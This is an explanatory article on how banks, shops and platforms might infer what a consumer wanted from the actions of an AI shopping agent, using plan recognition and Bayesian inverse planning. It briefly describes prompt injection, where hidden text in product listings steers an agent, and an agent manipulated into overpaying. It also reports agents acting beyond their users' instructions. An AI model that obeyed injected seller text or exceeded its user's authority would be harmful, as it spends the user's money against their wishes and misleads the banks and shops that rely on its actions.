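# Inferring a Person's True Intent from the Actions of Their AI Agent

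## What a bank or platform sees when an AI agent acts for someone

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that takes an instruction in ordinary words and carries it out over several steps. It can search shops, compare prices, fill in forms and, if its user has given it the means, pay. This work nearly always involves another party, such as a bank that moves the money, a shop that ships the goods or a platform that hosts the sale. Any of them may have to judge whether the user wanted what the agent did. A bank faces that question when it decides whether to let a payment through, and again if the customer later disputes it.

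Purchases made through AI agents are still rare. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent*, a trade report of May 2026, puts them at about 0.4% of online commerce worldwide by volume and 0.2% by value. It also cites a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, in which 9% were open to letting an agent buy on its own within limits they set. The report's forecasts for agent-assisted consumer spending reach $3–5 trillion by 2030.

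An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, a term Ferreira (2026) borrows from principal–agent theory in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*. When the principal is a consumer, "the user" means the same thing. The observer is the third party (bank, card network, shop or platform) that sees some of the agent's actions and judges what the principal wanted. An observer's trace is the record of those actions that it can see, and two observers of the same purchase can have very different traces.

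### Ana's shoes

Ana tells her agent to buy trail shoes under £120. The agent buys a pair for £115, although an adequate pair cost £70. At least four stories end in that payment:

- Ana wanted the better pair. She named a ceiling because she was happy to spend up to it, and the agent served her well.
- The agent misread her. She wanted something cheap that would do, and the agent treated her ceiling as a budget to use up.
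- A seller's listing steered the agent towards the dearer pair.
- Ana wanted the £115 pair, has since thought better of it, and now denies that she ever did.

The agent kept to the limit in all four cases, so a price check would pass them all. People who handle card disputes already expect this mixture. *2026 the year of the AI agent buying spree*, from the Merchant Risk Council, a payments and fraud trade association, predicts disputes over wrong sizes and misread preferences, as well as buyer's remorse, which it places at the edge of "friendly fraud" (a customer's false dispute of a genuine purchase). The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, gives the example of an agent that books travel that fits the customer's schedule but not their preferences. The payment system has no reason to flag such a booking, but the customer has reason to object, and many customers in that position go straight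 to the dispute process.

### From what she wanted to what the agent did

Ana put her intent into an instruction. The agent interpreted the instruction and acted on its interpretation. Something can go wrong at each of these three steps.

Her five-word instruction leaves out a good deal. She did not say whether she would gladly spend £120 or be annoyed at paying that much, how she weighs grip against price, or whether the shoes have to last one weekend or three winters. She may not have decided these things herself, in which case she had nothing more to pass on.

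The agent then has to fill the gaps. In the usual pattern, as Mastercard describes it, the user sets an objective and steps away, and the agent interprets it, weighs the options and acts, often across several sites and over some time. The agent may fill a gap with something from earlier conversations, a default from its training, or a guess at what most shoppers mean, and whatever it uses shapes the purchase even though Ana didn't say it. An agent that treats a price ceiling as a target spends £115 without triggering an error message.

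An agent can understand a person's request correctly and still act on it wrongly. It may pick the wrong size from a menu or rely on a price that has changed. Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's global head of merchant services, raised the possibility of a more basic error in an interview with Payments Dive: "Could the agent hallucinate and buy something we didn't tell it to buy?"

Sellers can influence the agent at either of these later steps, because it reads what they write. Prompt injection is text that, when the agent reads it, makes the agent act against its principal's wishes. An example would be a sentence buried in a product page that tells any AI shopper only this product meets the buyer's requirements, if the agent acted on it. Manipulation can also be open, as in a viral video Mastercard recounts in which an agent ends up agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread.

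Agents can also hand parts of a job to other agents, and Ferreira points out that whoever assigns a subtask may then not be the ultimate principal. The agent that pays for Ana's shoes might have received only another agent's paraphrase of her words.

Ana's false denial differs from the other cases because nothing in the chain failed. Her intent, her instruction, the agent's reading of it and the agent's action were all consistent, but what she later told the bank did not match what she had wanted. An observer working backwards from the payment must therefore find out whether a link failed, and also decide how far to believe the only person who knows the original intent.

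### Three things "what she wanted" may mean

"True intent" can mean more than one thing. It can mean what Ana asked for, which was trail shoes under £120. By that standard the purchase was right, but the £70 pair or a £119 pair in a colour she hates would have been right too.

It can also mean what Ana would have chosen if she had seen the £70 and £115 pairs of shoes and their reviews. This meaning comes closest to intent, which is what the principal wanted from the task, as distinct from what she said or signed. It is also the hardest to observe, because Ana used an agent to avoid looking at shoes and so never made the choice. In ordinary online shopping, the customer looks at the options and then clicks. Mastercard notes that payment systems have relied for decades on that one act, whether a tap, a PIN or a click on "buy", to establish what the customer authorised and when. When Ana delegates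 the purchase, she no longer performs that act, so the best evidence of her choice is missing.

The phrase can also mean what Ana says afterwards. By then she has seen her statement and perhaps worn the shoes up a hill, and £115 depends on her answer. Her account is still evidence, but an honest customer whom the agent misread and one who changed her mind would tell the bank much the same thing.

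These meanings of intent differ even in ordinary complaints. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's note on agent purchases, lists disappointments that will lead customers to seek returns or chargebacks (reversals of a card payment through the bank), including flight times the customer dislikes, too many connections and the wrong hotel. If the customer named a hotel, booking a different one goes against what they said. Flight times the customer dislikes may not go against any instruction, but still differ from what the customer would have picked from the list. Some customers will have found the times acceptable until their plans changed.

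### Who sees what

A bank usually sees the payee, the amount, the time and a code for the payee's line of business. For Ana's purchase, it sees a shoe retailer, £115 and a Tuesday evening. Some business card payments include a list of items, but consumer payments rarely do, so her bank cannot tell that the shoes were trail shoes or that a £70 pair existed. It may not even know that an agent was involved. If Ana gave the agent her card number, the payment details can look much the same to the bank as if she had typed them herself.

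A shop knows what the agent put in the basket and what else was for sale at what price, and its servers can log which pages the agent opened and in what order. The shop is also well placed to find any text in its listings meant to steer agents, though it has good reason not to disclose such text if it wrote it. The law firm Hogan Lovells observes that merchants and payment providers now see less of the human and more of an automated request, which weakens some familiar fraud controls.

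The agent's provider sees the conversation and normally also a log of what the agent read and did. This is the fullest of the three traces, but the provider may receive nothing if the agent runs on Ana's own computer. Even a complete transcript records only her instruction, and it shows her intent only as far as she put it into words.

The bank that receives Ana's dispute has the sparsest record of what happened. Most of the evidence that could distinguish the four explanations is held by others. Signs that the agent misread her request would be in the conversation, which the provider holds. Signs that the agent was steered would be in the listing and the agent's log. A false denial by Ana might leave no evidence anywhere, unless she had told the agent to get the good ones.

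A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). The article covers a panel at the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks, where panellists discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that two months earlier, six banks had called for an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do. In the same week, Pizzolato (2026) reported in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks had published principles for agentic commerce, while payment companies and financial start-ups were already pressing ahead with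 the technology.

A detailed proposal for such a record appeared in Fortune (2026). The retailer would log the agent, a reference number for the task, the rule it checked, the time, the decision and the outcome. The payment service would keep the same reference number, and the agent's provider would keep the instruction itself and the rule the user approved. Someone settling a dispute could then use the number to match the three records. This would help Ana's bank a great deal, because it currently has no way to see her five words, though it would still have to infer her intent from them.

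JPMorgan Chase, by contrast, blocks outside agents. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced in October 2026 that the bank was stopping them from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). By 13 November it was also blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). The bank can block only the agents it recognises, and its statement to Hong covers the cases "when we detect" one. Detection is evidently imperfect across the industry. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that unvetted agents were reaching accounts at US banks, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among those hurrying to contain the risk. Sources at several banks said that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions (Bonk,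 *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, 2026). They may well be right, but a bank could not establish this from account records alone, because it would need the customer's word or the provider's log to know what the instructions had been.

### Weighing one explanation against another

An observer with a partial trace can still reason about which explanation is more probable. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation H once some evidence E has come in:

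P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the explanation before the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true. Odds are easier to use when comparing two explanations. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed action is under one explanation than under the other.

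This example uses invented figures and only two of the four explanations for Ana's purchase. Suppose that of every 100 shoe purchases by agents, 90 are what the customer wanted and 10 happen because a listing steered the agent, and that the price is within £10 of the customer's limit in 30% of the wanted purchases and 60% of the steered ones. An observer who knows Ana's limit learns that her agent paid £115, which is within £10 of it. Of the 100 purchases, 27 wanted ones and 6 steered ones are that close to the limit. The probability that Ana's purchase was steered is therefore 6 in 33, or about 18%, up from 10% before the observer knew the price. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 30%, which is 2, so the odds of steering double from 1:9 to 2:9.

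A ratio of 2 is weak evidence. An observer that refused every purchase so close to the limit would be wrong 27 times out of 33. A fuller trace can do far better. Say the shop's log has the agent opening a page with hidden text addressed to AI shoppers, and say this happens in every steered purchase and in 2% of the others. That fact has a likelihood ratio of 50, and it lifts the odds from 2 to 9 to 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%. (The multiplication assumes that wanted purchases near the limit are no more likely than other wanted purchases to pass through such a page.)

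The payment doesn't help the bank distinguish between some explanations. If Ana wanted the £115 pair, her agent's actions were the same whether she later kept quiet or denied wanting it. The likelihood ratio between those two cases is 1, so the payment doesn't change their odds. If Ana complains, it becomes unlikely that she was happy with the purchase, but a customer would also complain if the agent had misread her or a seller had steered it. The bank then has to weigh how often each kind of customer complains.

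The observer needs a source for these percentages. The figure "60% of steered purchases land near the limit" describes how a particular kind of agent behaves under a particular kind of pressure. If that figure is wrong, the observer will reach the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct.

There are four competing views on how far an observer can rely on such reasoning. The first is that actions reveal goals, so an observer with a good enough model of how agents choose can infer what the user wanted from what the agent did. The second is that actions alone cannot identify intent, because different wishes, combined with different habits in the agent, can lead to exactly the same actions. The third is that users should sign their instructions in advance in a machine-readable mandate, so that a shop or bank can check a purchase against it instead of guessing. The fourth is that rules about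 authority and who bears losses should replace inference. US law on debit payments already works in a similar way, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). It presumes that a consumer who gives an agent the credentials to pay has authorised the transfer, even if the consumer didn't intend it.

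## The view that actions reveal goals, and the methods of plan recognition

People mostly act for reasons, and those reasons limit what they do. Someone travelling to Leeds, for example, does not buy a ticket to Penzance. An observer who knows how people normally carry out a task can therefore infer the goal from a few of the steps. Artificial intelligence researchers have been writing programs that do this since the 1970s. They call the task plan recognition when the program infers both the actor's goal and the plan for achieving it, and goal recognition when it infers only the goal.

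The idea has practical uses. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) mentions user interfaces that suggest the next step once they have recognised what the user is trying to do, and security systems that take countermeasures once they have recognised an intruder's plan. An optimist about AI agents would say that a bank could likewise recognise a person's plan from the payments their agent makes.

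### Plan libraries

The early methods relied on a plan library, which lists the goals an actor might have and the steps for each. Henry Kautz and James Allen set out the general form of this approach in 1986. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) illustrates it with a library of four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. A hunter gets a gun and goes to the woods, while a robber gets a gun and goes to the bank. Hiking takes only the trip to the woods, and cashing a cheque only the trip to the bank.

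Suppose the observer sees a man get a gun. The observer can't deduce why, because the library records that hunters get guns, not that people who get guns are hunters. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so that every step belongs to some activity in it. The man must then be hunting or robbing a bank. Kautz also assumes that a person's steps belong to as few separate activities as possible. If the man then goes to a bank, a robbery explains both steps, whereas the innocent explanation needs two activities, hunting and cashing a cheque. The observer therefore concludes that he is robbing the bank, unless they already know that he isn't.

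A bank statement would fit both assumptions poorly. It mixes the weekly shop with a birthday present and part of the spending on a holiday, often for several members of a household, so the explanation with the fewest activities will often be wrong. Completeness is even harder to achieve. Kautz calls it fundamental to the approach and restricts the method to stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list in advance every way of reaching a goal. Pereira (2020) points out in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* that even then the list takes a lot of work and expert knowledge. An actor may still use a plan that nobody thought to include.

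### Actors that ignore, help or resist the observer

How much a step reveals also depends on the actor's attitude to being watched. In keyhole recognition, the actor does not know about the observer and does nothing to help or hinder. In intended recognition, the actor chooses its steps so that the observer will understand them. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, by Persiani and Hellström, describes how a robot can do this by picking the available plan that best distinguishes its goal from the other goals an observer might suspect. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, extended plan recognition to actors that try to prevent the observer from inferring their plans, which required dropping the usual assumption that the observer sees every action.

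A shopping agent is normally a keyhole case, because its developer built it to complete the purchase, not to make its payments understandable to a bank. Most published methods suit such an agent, since according to Albrecht and Stone the vast majority assume that the actor is unaware of the observer. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well they would work on an agent that hides its user's goal, a problem that needs separate treatment.

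### Recognising a goal by its costs

A later approach replaces the library with a description of what actions are possible, and lets a planning program work out the plans. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner introduced it in 2009, but that version accepted a goal only if the observed actions fitted a perfectly efficient plan for it. A single detour could rule out every candidate. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. Their method goes like this:

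1. Describe the domain: the starting situation and the possible actions, with the conditions, effects and cost of each.
2. List the candidate goals, and give each a prior probability.
3. Record the observed actions in order. There may be gaps between them.
4. For each goal, have a planner find the cost of the cheapest plan that includes all the observed actions, and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. Subtract the second cost from the first to get Δ.
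5. Turn each Δ into a likelihood, and apply Bayes' rule.

The likelihood of the observed actions O, if the goal is G, is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The formula assumes that the probability of an actor following a plan falls exponentially with the plan's cost, at a rate set by the positive number β. The odds that the actor's plan includes the observed actions are then exp(−βΔ) to 1, and converting these odds to a probability gives the likelihood. If Δ is large and negative, reaching G without the observed actions would have a much higher cost, so the likelihood is close to 1. If Δ is large and positive, the observed actions are a detour on the way to G, so the likelihood is close to 0.

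For example, Ana's agent might make three card payments in one evening, for trail shoes, a waterproof jacket and a train ticket. The observer considers two goals that Ana may have, preparing for a walking weekend or giving her brother shoes and a jacket for his birthday. The costs, which are invented and in units that combine money and trouble, are 3 for the shoes, 3 for the jacket, 2 for the train, 4 for a room, 6 for a hire car and 1 for posting a parcel.

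| Goal | Cheapest plan with all three payments | Cheapest plan without at least one of them | Δ | P(O given the goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking weekend | Shoes, jacket, train, room: 12 | Shoes, jacket, hire car, room: 16 | −4 | 0.982 |
| Birthday present | Shoes, jacket, train to deliver them: 8 | Shoes, jacket, parcel post: 7 | +1 | 0.269 |

The last column uses β = 1. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the walking weekend is 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.269), or about 0.785. The shoes and the jacket fit both goals equally well. The difference comes from the train ticket, because a train is by far the cheapest way to get to a walking weekend and a slightly wasteful way to deliver a parcel.

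The answer depends on the priors and β, which someone has to supply. If presents were four times as common as walking weekends, the same three payments would give the weekend a probability of about 0.48. With equal priors, the probability is 0.61 when β is 0.2, which describes an actor that cares little about cost, and 0.99 when β is 5.

An example from Ramírez and Geffner shows why the comparison is with the optimal plan *without* the observed actions rather than simply the optimal plan. An actor on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and its first move is up. There are three possible goals, all higher on the grid, and one is directly above the start. Moving up is part of some shortest route to each goal, so checking only for wasted effort could not separate them. But an actor heading for the goal directly above had to start by moving up to avoid a detour, while an actor heading for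 either of the others could have started sideways. The upward move is therefore evidence for the goal directly above.

In a longer example, the actor crosses a grid towards one of six goals and takes a roundabout path. For the first three steps, three wrong goals are tied as the most likely. After the seventh step, a different pair of wrong goals is ranked highest, and the true goal is ranked first on its own only after the eleventh. The formula is working properly throughout, because the early steps did suit the other goals better. A bank that had to decide after three payments would likewise have had no way of knowing the true goal.

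The formula also takes a shortcut by comparing only the best plan of each kind, without adding up the alternatives. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives a likelihood of one half, although a full count would give one quarter. This error could matter in shopping, where there are many equally good ways to get the same thing.

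In tests on six domains, the method nearly always ranked the hidden goal highest or tied for highest. In one domain, an actor used lettered blocks to spell one of 20 possible words. Given a tenth of the actions, the method always ranked the right word highest, but on average six words tied for that rank. Given half of the actions, about two words tied. The method was slow because it had to solve two planning problems for each candidate goal. In the block domain, a planner that guaranteed optimal plans took 20 to 35 minutes per case. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but with it the method missed the right word every time when given a tenth of the actions, and in about a quarter of cases when given all of them.

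### When people take unnecessary steps

Those tests used computer-generated plans. In *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) tried the same family of methods on recordings of people cooking one of five recipes, and on a made-up case set in a small flat. In the made-up case, a woman drinks two beers in front of the television, then gets up and walks to the toilet. The method considered four goals and rated the toilet and the shower equally likely until the fifth of her last six steps. Including the beers made almost no difference, because drinking them wasn't a necessary step towards any of the goals and so counted as the same amount of wasted effort under each.

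The same thing can happen with payments. Suppose Ana's agent also buys a guide to hill walks, at a cost of 1. The probability of the walking weekend falls from 0.785 to about 0.69, although most people would now consider the weekend settled. The guidebook isn't necessary for the weekend, so the cheapest plan that doesn't include all four purchases leaves out only the guidebook. Δ for the weekend therefore rises from −4 to +1, while Δ for the present rises from +1 to +2.

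Wilken and colleagues addressed this by adding a statistical model that learns from past examples which situations tend to go with which goals. It needed only a handful of recorded cooking sessions, and the combination did better early on than plan costs alone. But the researchers knew which recipe each person was making. A bank has records of a huge number of past payments, but no record of what they were for unless customers dispute or explain them.

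### Landmarks

Some later methods avoid running a planner for every goal. They use landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal must contain. A program can work out an approximate set of landmarks for each goal in advance. When the actions come in, the method counts how many of each goal's landmarks it has seen:

landmark score of G = landmarks of G observed so far / all landmarks of G

The landmark method picks the goal with the highest score, and goals with equal scores tie. In Ana's case the walking weekend has three landmarks: the shoes, the jacket and the room. The train is not a landmark, because she could hire a car. The present has two, the shoes and the jacket. After the three payments the weekend scores 2/3 and the present scores 2/2, so the landmark method picks the present, whereas the cost method picked the weekend. Both methods are standard. The train ticket was the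 most informative payment for the cost method, but it doesn't count towards the landmark score. That score also favours goals that take few steps, since they look complete sooner.

### Language models as goal recognisers

A large language model already contains rough knowledge of how people travel, cook and shop, so it might recognise goals without anyone writing a library or working out landmarks. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) tested four models against the landmark method in four standard domains: stacking lettered blocks, following a person around a campus, delivering packages by truck, and moving containers with dock robots. The campus problems had two candidate goals each, the block problems about 20, and the problems in the other two domains about seven.

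Each model received a formal description of the domain, the starting situation, the candidate goals and between 10% and 100% of the actor's actions. It had to score every goal and return the one with the highest score, or all of them if several tied. An answer was correct if it included the true goal. The table gives averages across all four domains.

| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with all actions | Goals returned with 10% | Goals returned with all | Precision with 10% | Precision with all |
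|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 1.3 | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 1.3 | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0% | 23.9% |

The accuracy columns can mislead, because a recogniser that always returned every candidate would score 100%. In the block domain, given a tenth of the actions, GPT-5.4 returned 6.4 of about 20 goals on average, and the right one was among them 53% of the time. Picking that many goals at random would include the right one about 32% of the time. Precision corrects for this by scoring an answer as one divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and zero otherwise. It is roughly the success rate of a bank that has to settle on one explanation and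 picks at random from the set. When evidence was scarce, the landmark method had much higher precision than every model, including GPT-OSS, which had beaten it on accuracy. Wilken and colleagues use a stricter measure, counting an answer as correct only if the true goal is ranked first with no ties.

The size of the set also explains why GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped from 47% to 37% when it saw 30% of the actions instead of 10%. With more actions, it returned two goals instead of nearly five, and its precision rose from 15% to 22%, so the drop in accuracy does not mean it had become worse at the task.

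The recognisers differed in how much they gained from further evidence. GPT-4o started at about 45%, dipped to 32%, and ended at about 45% again. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are plausible and failed to combine the actions into a picture of what the actor had done. Its explanations were also unreliable. In one case it wrote that no candidate goal included a certain block, when several did. A bank that refused a payment on such grounds could not safely give the explanation to the customer.

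GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model when the researchers ran the test, but much stronger models have come out since, so its score doesn't show what the best models can do now. Even then, model size alone did not determine the results, since GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, beat GPT-5.4 throughout. It produced some 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4, which suggests that time spent reasoning accounted for part of the gap. The landmark method's near-perfect score with all the actions is probably more lasting evidence for the optimists, because it shows that actions do reveal goals in a closed world with a short list of goals and a complete trace.

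### One goal, several routes

Benchmarks of this kind may make recognition look easier than it is. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues observe in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (February 2026) that the standard test cases all come from planning programs that search in a similar way. The plans these programs produce share certain patterns, and a recogniser tested only on them may do well because of those patterns, whereas real actors reach the same goal by different routes.

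The researchers therefore generated five different plans for each goal and measured the share of these plans from which the landmark method could recognise the goal, which they call the Version Coverage Score. In one block-stacking example, with half of the actions visible, the method found the right goal from only one of the five plans. Across the whole set, with a tenth of the actions visible, 57% of the method's selections were correct if success on at least one of the five plans was enough, and 13% if it had to succeed on all five. With every action visible, the two figures were 95% and 93%.

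Some of that fall would occur even if the benchmark had no bias, because a method that was right two times in three, independently for each plan, would get all five right only about 13% of the time. The comparison with the older test cases is also unclear. Accuracy there was 85% with a tenth of the actions, and on the new cases it ranges from 76% to 89%, depending on how many of the five plans must succeed. (This measure also gives credit for rejecting wrong goals, so it runs higher than the accuracy in the language-model test.) The results do show that when few actions are observed, success depends heavily on which route the actor took. Two shopping agents from different companies could buy the same holiday in quite different ways, and a bank whose system had learned from one might fail to recognise the other.

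### What a bank would need to know

All these methods start from a list of candidate goals that contains the true one. A bank could list broad purposes such as travel, groceries and presents, and might be able to tell them apart fairly well from its records. But disputes are usually about finer distinctions, and nobody has a complete list of those. Ana's bank, for example, would know that the £115 was for shoes, but would need to know whether she wanted good shoes or cheap ones.

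The methods also need a known domain, including the starting situation. To work out Δ, an observer has to know what else the actor could have done and what it would have cost. A shop knows this for its own shelves, but a bank doesn't, nor does it know whether Ana already owns a waterproof jacket. Pereira notes that most recognition methods assume a complete and correct description of the domain, and develops versions that can handle uncertainty about some conditions and effects of actions. Those versions help when the description is incomplete, but a bank has almost no description at all.

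Accurate observations are the only requirement that a bank largely meets. Gusmão and colleagues excluded false observations from their test, and payment records rarely contain any. But the records are coarse and incomplete. "Paid a railway company" could describe a commute or a walking weekend, and the records omit whatever Ana buys with another bank's card.

The remaining assumption is that the actor is efficient. The cost method allows for some noise but still expects efficient plans to be more common than inefficient ones, an assumption of noisily rational choice that it shares with inverse planning. The observer brings this assumption to the evidence, and *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by letting the observer choose the weights: one who thinks the actor is rational gives short routes more weight, and one who thinks it is indifferent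 gives all routes the same weight. Most methods also assume that the actor's behaviour is fixed, including 23 of the 30 entries in Albrecht and Stone's table of plan-recognition research, but the company behind a shopping agent can change how it shops with an update.

Ana's shoes show how much depends on this. The shop, which knows its own prices, could try to infer whether she wanted an adequate pair for as little as possible or the better pair at £115. If she wanted the better pair, every successful plan included buying it, so the likelihood of the purchase is 1. If she wanted the cheap pair, the agent overspent by £45, and the likelihood is about 0.10, with cost measured in pounds and β set to 0.05. Starting from equal priors, the shop would be 91% sure that she wanted the better pair. But an agent that treats a price ceiling as a budget to use up would have paid £115 in either case. Both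 likelihoods are then 1, and the probability stays at 50%.

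## The view that actions reveal goals, and the methods of inverse planning

The shop's answer about Ana's shoes depended on how it assumed her agent would choose. Inverse planning makes that assumption explicit. The observer models how an actor with each possible goal would choose, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the choice.

Psychologists proposed inverse planning as a theory of how people understand one another. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) give the example of a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just finished an errand the onlooker missed, such as posting a letter. According to the theory, people can think of such explanations at once because they expect others to pursue their goals fairly efficiently,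 given what they believe about the world, and use that expectation to reason backwards from actions to goals and beliefs. The expectation seems to develop early. In experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, infants of six to twelve months expected even simple shapes on a screen to take an efficient route to a goal.

### Choosing well, most of the time

To calculate anything, an observer has to put a number on "fairly efficiently". The usual rule is

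P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here "value" is how good the action is for someone with that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the expression for every available action and divides each result by the total to get probabilities. This is the noisily rational rule, or Boltzmann rule, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energy of particles has the same form. Better actions are more probable, but no action has a probability of zero, so one mistake can't rule out the true goal, whereas a single detour could in Ramírez and Geffner's first method.

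As in the cost method, β sets how strongly the actor's choices depend on value. When β is 0, choices are random and provide no evidence about the actor's goal. When it is very high, a single choice can be nearly enough to identify the goal. An observer will treat accidents as evidence of what the actor wants if it sets β too high, and will ignore good evidence if it sets β too low.

### Aliens in a maze

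Baker and colleagues tested the theory with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants that the dot represented an intelligent alien filmed by scientists. In the first experiment, the dot headed for one of three goals, the animation paused partway, and 16 participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 participants saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw up to four complete journeys by one alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

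The researchers then compared these judgments with the output of four models. Three used inverse planning, each with a different definition of a goal. The fourth was a rule based only on the alien's latest move. The table shows the correlation between each model's output and people's judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none.

| Model | Goal judged as the alien moves | Earlier goal judged in hindsight | Route predicted from a new start |
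|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 in the first experiment is less impressive than it looks, because the latest-move rule scored 0.96. All four models gave similar answers on most paths, but they differed on the mazes where a wall had a gap. An alien that went round the wall was probably not heading for goal B, since the gap offered a shorter way there. Participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B even when the alien's latest moves fitted both equally well, which the latest-move rule did not predict. When the wall was solid, the same detour was little evidence of which goal the alien had, because there was no other way past. Similarly, the £115 price of Ana's purchase is evidence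 about her wishes only if the agent could have bought an adequate pair for less.

The third experiment was about stops on the way to a goal. A stop can explain any detour, so a model with no limit on the number of stops can explain any path perfectly. Under Bayes' rule, a more complicated goal starts with a lower prior probability, so it becomes more probable than a simpler one only if it explains the path much better. People behaved as if they were making the same trade-off. They inferred a stop when the detour was long, and became more confident when the alien passed through the same spot from several starting points.

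The value of β that best fitted people's judgments also varied. For the best model in each experiment, it was 2.0 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third. The second was the hindsight task, where participants read that the scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go, and the third had the tidiest paths. People apparently adjusted how much they read into a move according to how reliable they thought the mover was.

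These correlations measure agreement with human judgments, not how often those judgments are right, so they support inverse planning as a theory of how people read others. The participants also had two advantages that a bank looking at a card payment lacks. They knew that the dot was pursuing something, and in the first two experiments letters marked every goal it might have.

### Two goals for one pair of shoes

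The same rule can be applied to Ana's purchase. Suppose the shop considers two goals, "cheapest adequate pair" and "best pair within budget", and sells only two suitable pairs, at £70 and £115. For someone with the first goal, the £70 pair is worth 2 units more than the other. For someone with the second, the £115 pair is worth 2 units more. These values are invented, and β is 1. The probability that the agent buys the £115 pair is then

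- under "cheapest adequate pair": 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12
- under "best pair within budget": e² / (1 + e²) = 0.88

The likelihood ratio is e², or about 7.4. If the shop started with equal probabilities for the two goals, its probability for "best pair" is now 0.88.

But the shop may know that most of its customers want something cheap. Suppose it starts with 80% on "cheapest adequate pair". The odds on "best pair" are then 1 to 4, and the purchase raises them by a factor of 7.4 to 1.85 to 1, a probability of about 0.65. The purchase looked fairly conclusive before, but now there is about one chance in three that the agent got it wrong.

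| β | Chance of buying the £115 pair if she wanted the cheapest | Likelihood ratio | "Best pair", starting from 50% | "Best pair", starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 55 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The table understates the shop's difficulty, because β and the value gap appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling the gap has the same effect as doubling β. The shop therefore can't tell from this evidence whether an agent is being careful about a small difference or careless about a large one. Critics of this approach have gone further and proved that such inference needs assumptions that don't come from the actions.

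The answer also depends on what else the shop stocks. Suppose it has five equally good pairs at around £115 and still only one at £70. An agent trying to buy the cheap pair could now buy any of five more expensive pairs by mistake, instead of just one. The likelihood ratio falls from 7.4 to 2.4, and the shop that started from 20% ends at about 38% for "best pair" instead of 65%. The change in stock reverses the shop's conclusion, although nothing about Ana has changed.

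More purchases would help if each were an independent choice. If Ana's agent also bought the more expensive jacket and rucksack, with the same odds each time, the shop's probability would rise from 20% to 99%. The same logic applies to the alien that keeps passing through one spot. This reasoning fails if the agent has a habit of spending up to the limit.

### Actors who plan badly

The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as independent slips. But many real mistakes happen because a person makes a flawed plan, follows it faithfully, and discovers the flaw too late. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for inferring the goals of actors who make this kind of mistake.

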